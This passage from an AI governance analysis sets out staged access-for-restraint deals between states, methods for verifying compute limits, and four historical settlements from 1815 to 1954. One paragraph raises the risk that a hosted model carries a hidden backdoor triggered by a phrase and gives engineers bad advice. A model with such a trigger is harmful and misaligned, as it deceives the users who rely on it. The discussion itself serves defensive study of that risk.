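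Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reported in November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi refused to send the material abroad and asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later (Hindustan Times, *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*). In terms of the earlier example, he was saying that Iran put little value on the future of any deal with Washington. Dividing concessions into smaller steps helps little when a party holds that view.

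### An illustrative schedule for AI

The schedule below illustrates how an agreement could pair the forms of access described earlier with development limits. No government has proposed a schedule like it.

| Stage | The leader grants | The laggard accepts | Check before moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three months | Narrow hosted tools, for example for hospitals | It declares its large data centres and announces large training runs in advance | Inspectors compare the declaration with chip purchases and power use | The leader ends the tools, and the laggard stops reporting |
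| 2. Six months | A hosted older model for named public services | It trains nothing larger than its largest existing model | Inspectors visit the declared data centres | Both return to stage 1 |
| 3. Six months, renewable | A hosted current model, with filters and a volume limit for each user | It halts frontier development but keeps its staff and chips for permitted work | Inspectors visit again and test the laggard's newest models | The leader restricts access to the older model, and the laggard may train up to the stage 2 limit |
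| 4. Renewed every six months | The same service, plus an older model's weights deposited with a neutral host | It seals part of its training hardware | Inspectors monitor the seals continuously | The host runs the older model for the laggard, which may break the seals |

The schedule has no final delivery. Stage 4 continues for as long as both sides renew it, so each still has something to lose. Both sides have a form of snapback. If inspectors report a breach, access drops by one stage after 30 days unless a joint panel votes to keep it. If the leader cuts the service without such a report, the laggard's limit drops by one stage in the same way. Losing one stage is a smaller penalty than ending the agreement, so the other side is more likely to impose it. The agreement would also have to specify whether a state that had left could still file a complaint, as the United States tried to do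 in 2020 after leaving the Iran nuclear deal.

Compliance in the early stages would mainly show that the inspections and the service work. It would reveal little about either side's intentions. A laggard that planned to cheat would still declare its data centres for three months to get the medical tools, and a leader that planned to cut off service at stage 3 would still supply an older model until then. The halt at stage 3 would be the main test of those intentions.

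### Halting without dismantling

michel suggests that China could at first halt its frontier programme without fully dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This resembles the freeze at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, and has the same attraction for the weaker side. It also leaves the leader with the same worry, since the laggard could begin a forbidden training run within days. Stage 4 asks for seals for this reason, although a seal only gives warning.

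A halt is hard for the laggard to reverse because it falls further behind while the leader keeps working. Suppose it is seven months behind when it stops, and the leader continues at the same pace. The laggard would restart 13 months behind after a six-month stage and 31 months behind after two years, even if it had kept all its researchers and all its chips still worked. Hosted access is easy to restore or remove, so the laggard would be making the trade described earlier, taking an irreversible step in return for a reversible one, and the trade gets worse for it the longer the stage lasts. Short stages limit how much the laggard can lose before it finds out whether the leader is keeping its word.

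The nuclear deals worked on a much slower timetable. North Korea was to wait about nine years for its reactors, and Iran up to eight for the US administration to seek the repeal of US sanctions laws. If other developers match Mythos as soon as Anthropic expects, a two-year stage based on access to that model would offer the lagging state very little by the end. A fixed compute limit would also become less effective over time, because better training methods would let the state build stronger systems without exceeding it.

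Wasil and colleagues find that older security agreements also had to adapt to new technology, such as hypersonic weapons under the New START nuclear treaty, and they recommend that any body governing AI have strong technical expertise. An AI agreement could let such a body adjust the limits every few months. But if both governments had to approve each change, either could withhold approval to demand something extra. Setting the terms by formula would avoid some of these disputes. For example, access could follow the "one generation behind" rule, and the laggard's limit could be tied to tested ability.

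But each stage must last at least as long as inspectors need to check it. If they need six months to find a secret training run that a laggard can finish in four months, and stages are shorter than six months, the leader will have moved to the next stage before it learns of the breach. The laggard then receives two rounds of concessions for one act of cheating, which was enough to make cheating worthwhile in the worked example.

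## Verification on both sides

How long each stage must last depends on how quickly inspectors can find a breach, and that depends on what they are looking for. Most work on AI verification asks whether a state is developing AI that it promised not to develop. In a managed-access agreement the laggard has questions too, because it relies on a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The main claims to check are these:

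| Claim | Who needs to check it | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard has no hidden data centres | Leader | Chip registers, inspections, satellites, national intelligence |
| Its declared data centres train nothing above the limit | Leader | Workload classification, partial re-runs, network monitoring |
| It uses the hosted model as agreed | Leader | The provider's logs, checks on training data |
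| The hosted model is the one promised, at full quality | Laggard | Comparison tests, hardware attestation |
| The model has no hidden functions | Laggard | Expert testing of the weights |
| The provider does not exploit the laggard's queries | Laggard | Confidential computing |
| The leader keeps its promise of restraint | Laggard | National intelligence, and little else |

### Finding the chips

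A chip register records who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. Inspectors can confirm the entries by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states could start doing this immediately, since it requires access to buildings but no new technology.

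New chips are the easiest to register because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect tracking from factory to data centre to work (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Tracking chips made in China would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. They think investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

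Inspectors also have to look for undeclared data centres. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. The cooling equipment for a 1,000-chip site looks like that of a hospital or hotel. One program for recognising data centres from above found every site over 10 megawatts in its test and missed all the smaller ones.

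Intelligence agencies can search without the other state's permission, using informants and intercepted messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate layer of verification, but notes that third parties find such evidence hard to check. A government that accuses a lagging state on the word of a secret informant may not convince anyone else.

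### What the declared chips are doing

Counting chips does not show what they are running, because computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observe in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Workload classification is meant to infer what the chips are doing from outside signals such as power use.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a sensor on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 could reveal hidden training. Software learned from recordings of the chip's declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and idling. It flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. On the test day it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

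That is a good result from a small trial, which used a model far below frontier size. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre behaved the same way, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them. They would also have to supervise the first recording, because the method works only if that recording contains only declared work.

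Kimpson describes two other trials from 2026, in which software learned from labelled examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp's software reached 97 percent accuracy on model families that were not in its examples, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98 percent across nine types of chip. Both were less accurate against some kinds of concealment that were missing from the examples.

Classification can show that a chip is training something, but not how large the training run is. So that inspectors can check the size, the laggard reports its permitted runs and keeps the data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training. Inspectors randomly choose a stretch of training between two saved copies and repeat it on computers that both sides trust. If the result closely matches the second copy, this is good evidence that the laggard trained the model as it reported.

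Compute accounting then adds up the confirmed work and compares it with what the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100-equivalents. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which inspectors confirm 7 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, the missing 200,000 chip-hours are enough for 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This is well below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but four such months would exceed it, so the inspectors would have to keep a running total.

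Inspectors also need to know that nobody has altered the records. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. The laggard can hand over hashes at once and keep the data secret until inspectors ask for a sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. Optical splitters show the operator exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The device would make it hard to send the results of undeclared work out through the monitored cables. It was still a design in June 2026, but the paper estimates that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

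### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data moving between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could start the personnel-based layers fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work if the staff were loyal to a cheating government. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

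The other large survey of 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. Under these conditions, the survey finds that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. It rates devices outside the chip as more promising than new features inside it. Some of these devices might take only several months to build and install, while a new feature inside the chip would take years to spread, and nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

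Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Cloud providers' billing records and rough power monitoring are ready now. Counting operations on the chip itself would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour putting a secure processor next to each AI chip to block forbidden work, not just report it. One use they suggest, subsidised use of frontier models for states that do not develop their own, is almost exactly a managed-access agreement. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed this kind of device as needing research and development.

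In the illustrative schedule, stage 1 could rely on existing methods because inspectors would compare a declaration with chip purchases and power use. Stages 2 and 3 are harder to verify because the laggard could keep using its chips for permitted work, and inspectors would have to establish what the chips were being used for. Stage 4 is technically simpler because the hardware is sealed and inspectors only have to confirm that it is switched off.

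### Checking a hosted model

The laggard's simplest method is a comparison test, in which it periodically sends the hosted model a fixed set of questions and compares the results with a reference recorded when the agreement began. Suppose the promised model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so a fall to 75 percent would be strong evidence that the service had got worse. A fall to 79 percent could easily be chance, and detecting a real decline of that size with the same confidence would take about 25,000 questions.

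Such tests show how the service behaves on the questions asked, but not which weights produced the answers. Hardware attestation can help identify the weights. The chip checks its software when it starts and uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of what it is running. If the statement includes a hash of the weights, the lagging state can compare it with the hash of the model both sides agreed on.

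A promise of access "one generation behind" is harder to check, because the laggard would need to know what the leader's newest model can do, even if that model is unreleased. Baker and colleagues list a similar rule requiring a developer to share its best models. To prove compliance, the leader would have to declare its training runs and probably open its data centres to inspection, which it might well refuse to do.

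Confidential computing protects the data the laggard sends. The laggard encrypts its queries so that only an approved program on a particular chip can read them. Its engineers can examine the program in advance to confirm that it does not save the queries or pass them on. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated a related method with Britain's AISI and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected shared code and then ran it on data they kept secret from each other. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that current versions of confidential computing are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because their designers did not build them to resist a great power.

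This privacy conflicts with the leader's need to watch for distillation and other misuse. The two sides might resolve this by running the misuse filter inside the protected program and letting out only alarms and the number of requests from each account. The laggard would want to read the filter's code, but the leader would not want the laggard's engineers to know exactly what the filter looks for, so a neutral body might have to examine the code for both.

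Even full logs would record only what the laggard asked, not what it did with the answers. Inspectors could look for copied answers in the training data of its declared runs. Baker and colleagues think states could verify a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. A small amount of distillation might therefore go unnoticed.

The hardest question about the model itself is whether it has a hidden function, such as giving engineers bad advice when a certain phrase appears. Attestation can show that the laggard is using the same weights its experts tested, and confidential computing could let them test those weights thoroughly without taking a copy. But no test can rule out a response to a phrase that nobody tried. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is not yet advanced enough to verify many important properties of AI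 systems. For now, a laggard can only limit the damage by having people or other software check the model's answers.

### Managed access in chemical inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Governments and chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets, so the convention provides for managed access, in which the inspected state may hide things unrelated to chemical weapons as long as the inspectors can still determine whether it is complying.

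The state may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors do not learn a company's recipes. It may also ask them to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. Apparently no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so the procedure is untested in a real dispute.

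In a data centre, inspectors might need to check whether a particular hall has trained a model above the limit. The operator could cover network diagrams and switch off screens. Inspectors could choose racks at random, count the chips and attach sensors. A sealed computer could then report only whether the readings matched the declared work, much like the restricted chemical analysis.

The state might keep a military hall closed to inspectors, but it would then have to provide other evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe one option, which is to limit how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips (128 per group, for example). The connection could carry text answers to users but would be too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code.

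Harack and colleagues warn that human inspectors, unlike computers, can't have their memories wiped, which is a reason to let software handle the most sensitive data. They still see a role for people when the automated results are unclear, and mention that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

The inspected state will also want to examine the inspectors' equipment. The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly over each other's territory, but the observed state may first check the aircraft and its sensors, or provide its own aircraft, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* A lagging state could check power sensors in the same way. The paper also describes verification as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research between rivals, and cites US-Soviet work on ways to verify nuclear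 agreements.

### The R Street objection

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talks with China about AI but opposes any formal limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before a 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, argues that limits reward a side that cheats if the other cannot detect it. Its main example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while states that kept the treaty held back. R Street expects the same problem with AI, because a research programme that breaks the rules would look just like one that follows them. It adds that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, which naval treaties used to limit battleships.

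The Soviet case is strong evidence against a ban without inspections, since the convention provided for no inspectors. One sign of the programme emerged in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. A right to demand inspections might not have ended the programme, but it would have forced Moscow to let inspectors in or openly refuse them.

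R Street is right that nothing measures AI capability as neatly as tonnage measures a ship. A large training run still needs a lot of hardware, though, and that makes large violations much easier to detect than small ones. At the same speed per chip as in the accounting example, a forbidden run would take this long:

| Size of the run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
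| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9½ months |

Two of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. A lagging state would need almost 80,000 chips and almost 80 megawatts of power to exceed that limit within a year. Scher and colleagues proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed in a month.

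Even the higher limit is not completely safe. Many small sites might train a model together. The million or so unaccounted-for chips would be more than enough for this, although they are probably spread across many owners and countries. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Random checks of records are also more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 300 checks, that probability is 95 percent if 1 percent of the records are false, but only 26 percent if 0.1 percent are. In the second case, inspectors need about 3,200 checks to reach 96 percent.

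Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every breach. In the earlier example of phased concessions, the laggard gained 25 by cheating on one step but lost future benefits worth 36 if the leader noticed, so cheating would not be worthwhile if the chance of getting caught exceeded about 70 percent. Stafford and Trager likewise found that some agreements can survive even when the laggard can do research in secret.

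R Street's objection is convincing against a strict limit that small programmes could break, but much weaker against a high limit backed by inspections. Any fixed compute limit still becomes less effective as training methods improve, and Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to monitor the frontier while states prepare defences.

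### What inspectors cannot check

The laggard can see at once whether the leader is still supplying the service, but not whether the leader's armed forces have a secret model or how they plan to use it. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today and to a limited extent after five years of work, because armies would resist the openness required. Harack suggests that a state could at least prove that its civilian data centres were not doing military work. That would help, but inspections cannot establish a future president's intentions.

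A promise not to steal weights is nearly as hard to check. A stolen copy could sit on a disk for years, and inspectors might notice it only when the lagging state ran it on many chips.

The leader would therefore get better evidence about whether the laggard was keeping its most important promise, the development limit, than the laggard would get about the leader's restraint. More inspectors would not correct this imbalance, so the laggard would do better to ask for a guarantee that penalizes a breach, such as the deposits that Patell and Guest describe.

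## Settlements with dissatisfied powers: France, Japan and Germany

Governments have often had to settle with a state that disliked the terms and might later become strong enough to overturn them. Four such settlements, made between 1815 and 1954, combined limits, guarantees and phased concessions in ways that a managed-access agreement might copy. Two lasted and two collapsed within fifteen years.

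### What makes a power dissatisfied

A dissatisfied power is a state strong enough to disturb the international order and unhappy with its place in it. The idea comes from power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958. In his account, the strongest state sets up rules and institutions that suit it, and states that benefit from them support it. Weak states that dislike the rules can do little about them. The risk of a major war is highest when a rising state that dislikes the rules approaches the leader's strength. Organski's successors put that point at 80 percent of the leader's power, which they usually measure by economic output, adjusted for how well the government can use it.

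Dissatisfaction is much harder to measure. Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, find problems with the usual indicators. The most common indicator compares a state's alliances with the leading state's, but two states can share interests without signing a treaty. Another uses the interest rate a state pays on its debt, but lenders also charge more when they expect a war. Neither indicator measures the gap between what a state gets and what it thinks it deserves.

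Greve and Levy argue that status is often a large part of that gap. They study Japan's decision to fight China in 1894. Japan fought partly because Chinese control of Korea threatened its security and economic interests. It also resented its low place in a regional order centred on China and wanted the European powers to recognise it as one of them. Several earlier crises had passed without war, and Japan attacked only after its power had caught up with China's.

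Access to a hosted model could make a country richer and help it defend its networks, but it would not remove the fear that the leader's armed forces have something better. It could also worsen resentment over status, because the laggard becomes a customer that has promised not to compete. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely out of similar resentment. China may be near the 80 percent line in economic output, depending on the measure, but it has far less AI compute than the United States. It could therefore be a laggard in AI and a serious challenger in most other respects.

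### France, 1815–1818

The states that defeated Napoleon in 1814 gave France lenient terms. France kept its borders of 1792 with some additions and paid no indemnity, according to EBSCO. Napoleon came back from exile within a year, and many French people supported him. After his final defeat at Waterloo, Prussia wanted to take large parts of France. According to History Home's *The Second Treaty of Paris, 20 November 1815*, the rivalry among the victors and their wish to keep the restored Bourbon king, Louis XVIII, on his throne were reasons not to allow this.

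The new treaty (Napoleon-Empire, *Second Treaty of Paris, November 20, 1815*) reduced France roughly to its 1790 borders and required it to pay 700 million francs. A separate convention, published in The Gazette, spread the payment evenly over five years. France also had to maintain an allied army of up to 150,000 men in its frontier fortresses. But the treaty did not limit the size of the French army. Its only lasting arms restriction required France to demolish the fortress of Huningue, near Basel, and never rebuild it.

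France mainly wanted the foreign troops to leave and the other great powers to accept it as one of them again. The treaty limited the occupation to five years and gave France a way to shorten it. After three years, the allied rulers would consider with the French king whether France had become calm enough for them to withdraw. Historians call this an "occupation of guarantee". *The Occupation of France after Napoleon* (Age of Revolutions, 2019) notes that even the French had largely forgotten it.

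Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the terms through an alliance signed on the same day as the treaty. They could check compliance fairly easily because they could see whether each payment arrived, and their ambassadors in Paris met regularly to follow French politics. France borrowed from the banks Baring and Hope to keep up its payments, and in 1817 the allies withdrew about a fifth of their army.

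At a congress in Aix-la-Chapelle in the autumn of 1818, the four powers fixed France's remaining debt at 265 million francs, agreed to remove their troops by the end of November, and invited France to join their future consultations, but they also privately renewed their alliance against it. Some townspeople cheered when British soldiers marched out of Calais on 28 November (Garston, *Armies of Occupation, Part I*). France did not fight any of the four again until 1854, when it joined Britain against Russia in the Crimean War.

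It is debatable how much of this long peace was due to the settlement. One explanation is that the allies gave France a reason to comply and then kept their side of the bargain. Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, also counts the occupation as a success, but explains such outcomes partly by how much the occupied country's elite would lose by complying. On that view, Louis XVIII had little to lose because he owed his throne to the allies. The French were also tired after more than twenty years of war.

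The revolution of 1830 overthrew the Bourbons, but the new French government still did not attack the four powers, so the peace cannot have depended only on a grateful king. This is only a partial test of the settlement, because the occupation had ended twelve years earlier and France may have seen little chance of winning.

### Japan, 1922

Japan came to the Washington naval conference in November 1921 as one of the victors of the First World War, so nobody could dictate terms to it. It was building a fleet it could barely afford, in competition with the United States, which could build far more.

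The treaty of February 1922, whose text is in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, limited the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan thus accepted three-fifths of the American total. (The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the ratio as 15:15:10, but the treaty's own figures work out at 15:15:9.)

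Japanese naval planners had asked for seven-tenths of American strength. They believed that an attacking fleet had to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. At that ratio the American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's, which they considered safe, but at three-fifths it would be 67 percent stronger.

Japan accepted the lower ratio in exchange for limits on American and British bases in the Pacific. Under Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States could build no new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines, Guam and most of its other Pacific islands, though Hawaii was exempt. An American fleet would therefore have to fight some 6,000 kilometres from its nearest major base, which reduced the value of its extra ships. Britain accepted the same freeze for Hong Kong and for its Pacific islands east of 110° east, which left it free to fortify Singapore.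 Japan froze fortifications on its own outlying islands, including Taiwan.

The freeze on bases is the closest to a promise of restraint in these four cases, because the stronger side limited its own ability to attack. The sacrifice may have been small, since Congress probably would not have paid for the bases anyway. In Washington, Japan also lost its alliance with Britain, which ended when a separate treaty among four Pacific powers took effect, as the text in *Directory and Chronicle 1922* (1922) shows. That treaty offered only consultation in place of the alliance.

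The naval treaty did not provide for inspectors, but each government had to tell the others the name, dimensions and construction dates of every replacement ship, and foreign naval attachés could watch a battleship being built for years. Smaller ships were harder to judge, and several Japanese cruisers exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons per ship. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the competition shifted to them. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930 and reproduced by NavWeaps, set cruiser totals for the three largest naval powers and barred all five signatories from laying down replacement battleships until the end of 1936.

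The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, the United States and Britain refused, and Japan gave notice on 29 December. The United States, France and Britain signed a weaker successor in 1936 (NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*), but Japan did not.

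People disagree about whether the ratio itself caused the break. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, describes a quarrel between two admirals named Kato at the Washington conference. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan could not afford an arms race or a war with the United States. Kato Kanji, his naval adviser, considered it an insult and a danger. The minister died in August 1923, a week after the treaty came into force. Over the next decade, Kato Kanji's followers, who continued to resent the ratio for marking Japan as inferior, took control of the navy.

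The other explanation is that Japan changed for reasons that had little to do with battleships. The Depression ruined many Japanese farmers and exporters, the army seized Manchuria in 1931 without the cabinet's approval, and naval officers murdered the prime minister in 1932. Any treaty that required cooperation with Washington would have struggled after that. Both explanations can be true, because the crisis gave power to naval hardliners who had made the ratio their cause. The treaty still prevented a battleship race for more than a decade, and Japan ended it lawfully instead of breaking it in secret.

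### Germany, 1925

After the First World War, Allied troops occupied the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France and Belgium. France hoped to draw the region into its sphere of influence, according to 1914-1918-online. The Treaty of Versailles permanently banned German forces from the Rhineland. In 1923, French and Belgian troops seized the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, to collect unpaid reparations.

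In February 1925 Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, proposed that the states concerned jointly guarantee the Franco-German border and the demilitarised Rhineland. His British counterpart, Austen Chamberlain, hesitated but then supported the idea as a way to calm French fears of a German revival, as History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2015) recounts. Stresemann wanted to prevent another occupation of the Ruhr, get foreign troops out of Germany and end its isolation. He also hoped to revise the border with Poland later.

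The *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*, published by the Office of the Historian, contains the agreement reached at Locarno that October. Germany promised never to attack France or Belgium, and they made the same promise to Germany. Britain and Italy guaranteed the agreement by promising to help whichever side was attacked. Germany in effect gave up its claim to Alsace-Lorraine and voluntarily accepted the demilitarised zone that Versailles had imposed. The treaty could take effect only after Germany joined the League of Nations, which it did in September 1926 with a permanent seat on its Council.

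The text set no timetable for ending the occupation, but Allied troops left the northern zone within months, the middle zone in 1929 and the last zone in June 1930, five years earlier than Versailles required. The Allied inspectors monitoring German disarmament had left in January 1927, although Germany was secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union.

On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised zone, and everybody knew the same day. The League's Council confirmed the breach on 19 March, and under the treaty's wording the guarantors should have come to France's help at once. None sent troops, though Britain held limited military talks with France and Belgium. Italy was itself under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia.

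One view is that Locarno failed because of its design. It protected only Germany's western neighbours. *Locarno, Treaty of*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the agreements did not commit Germany to its eastern borders. France signed separate guarantees with Poland and Czechoslovakia, and *Locarno 1925*, by historians at the British Foreign Office, says the negotiators kept the eastern treaties out of the main pact. Britain had promised to defend France and Germany against each other, so it could hardly plan a joint defence with either.

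The wording also allowed a guarantor not to act. In an emergency, it had to act before the League had decided, but only once it was satisfied that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that troops massing in the zone made immediate action necessary. Within days, London's Daily Telegraph stressed that Britain kept the full right to judge when it had to intervene, according to a report in Papers Past's *Peace of Europe*.

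The opposing view is that Locarno was working until Germany's government changed. Patrick Cohrs's 2006 history of the period describes it as the beginning of a durable peace that the Depression cut short. Stresemann died in October 1929, mass unemployment followed, and Hitler took office in 1933. No German government sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland between Locarno and then.

Germany broke its promise because its government changed, and it faced no penalty because of how the agreement was designed. This is Patell and Guest's type-shift problem, except that the weaker side's intentions changed instead of the leader's. Locarno's guarantee failed when a hostile government came to power, a case any guarantee has to cover. The Allies had also given up an army already on the Rhine, which was hard to restore, in exchange for a promise that Hitler could break in a morning.

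### West Germany, 1954

Nine years after the Second World War, West Germany was still formally under occupation. Its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted sovereignty and protection from the Soviet Union, and the Americans wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe. France feared a new German army, and in August 1954 its parliament rejected a plan to merge national forces into a single European one.

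Within two months, the governments agreed instead to bring West Germany and Italy into the Brussels Treaty, a defence pact that Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had made in 1948. The new protocols, printed in the Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955), capped the forces that each member could place under NATO's command on the European mainland in peacetime. No member could exceed its cap without the consent of every other member. West Germany's ceiling was 12 divisions, about 1,350 aircraft and a light coastal navy. The agreement containing the exact ceilings was secret, but German officials had confirmed these figures.

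Adenauer also promised not to manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on West German territory. NATO's supreme commander would inspect force levels and report to the members, and a new Agency for the Control of Armaments, based in Paris according to Hansard (1954), would check weapons.

In return, the occupation ended in May 1955 and West Germany joined NATO. The text in CVCE's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (2003) required members to give any member attacked in Europe "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". This obligation was to last at least fifty years. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of the members.

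The members also took some care over West Germany's status when drafting the terms. The force ceilings covered France, Italy and the others in the same article as West Germany, so they did not look like a punishment. The original Brussels Treaty had mentioned steps to take "in the event of renewal by Germany of a policy of aggression". The members replaced that phrase with one about promoting the unity of Europe, which removed an insult without giving anything up.

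The settlement held. The members gradually lifted the controls on West Germany's conventional weapons, and in 1990 a united Germany repeated its promise not to have nuclear, biological or chemical ones. The protocol that created the Agency remained in force until June 2011, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol No.IV on the Agency of Western European Union*.

The inspections probably deserve little of the credit. The ceiling on divisions was also the number NATO wanted, and West Germany did not reach it until the mid-1960s. The Agency never put its controls on nuclear and biological weapons into operation. Adenauer's promise also had a gap, because it covered only manufacture on West German territory. In 1957 and 1958 his defence minister discussed producing nuclear weapons jointly with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle came to power in France and ended the project. An AI development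 limit could have the same gap if it banned large training runs at home but not on rented chips abroad.

Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004) attributes much of the success to the Soviet threat. He compared 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and found that they fail more often than they succeed. An occupation has the best chance when the population sees a need for it, when both sides fear a common enemy, and when the occupier can credibly promise to leave. West Germany met all three conditions, but he warns against treating such an unusual case as a model. The historian Marc Trachtenberg puts more weight on American troops and on keeping West Germany without nuclear weapons. In his view a stable settlement came only in 1963, which would mean that the 1954 agreements began the settlement but don't fully explain it.

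### The four settlements compared

| | France, 1815 | Japan, 1922 | Germany, 1925 | West Germany, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aims | Foreign troops out, return to great-power rank | Security in the western Pacific, equal standing, lower costs | No second Ruhr, troops out, later changes in the east | Sovereignty, protection from the Soviet Union |
| What it received | Early evacuation, a place in great-power consultations | A freeze on American and British island bases | A guaranteed western border, a League Council seat, early evacuation | Sovereignty, NATO membership, a defence guarantee |
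| What it gave up | Border territory, 700 million francs | Parity in capital ships, the British alliance | Alsace-Lorraine, the right to station troops in the Rhineland | Larger forces, manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
| Who guaranteed the terms | Four powers with an army in France | Nobody | Britain and Italy | NATO members with troops in the country |
| How others checked | Payments, ambassadors, the occupying army | Notices about new ships, no inspectors | Open observation of the zone | NATO inspections, an arms-control agency |
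| How long it lasted | Occupation of three years, then peace with the four powers until 1854 | In force from 1923 to 1936 | In force from 1926 to 1936 | From 1955, with the last protocols ending in 2011 |
| Why it ended | France had met the terms | Japan gave notice | Germany broke it | The members no longer needed it |

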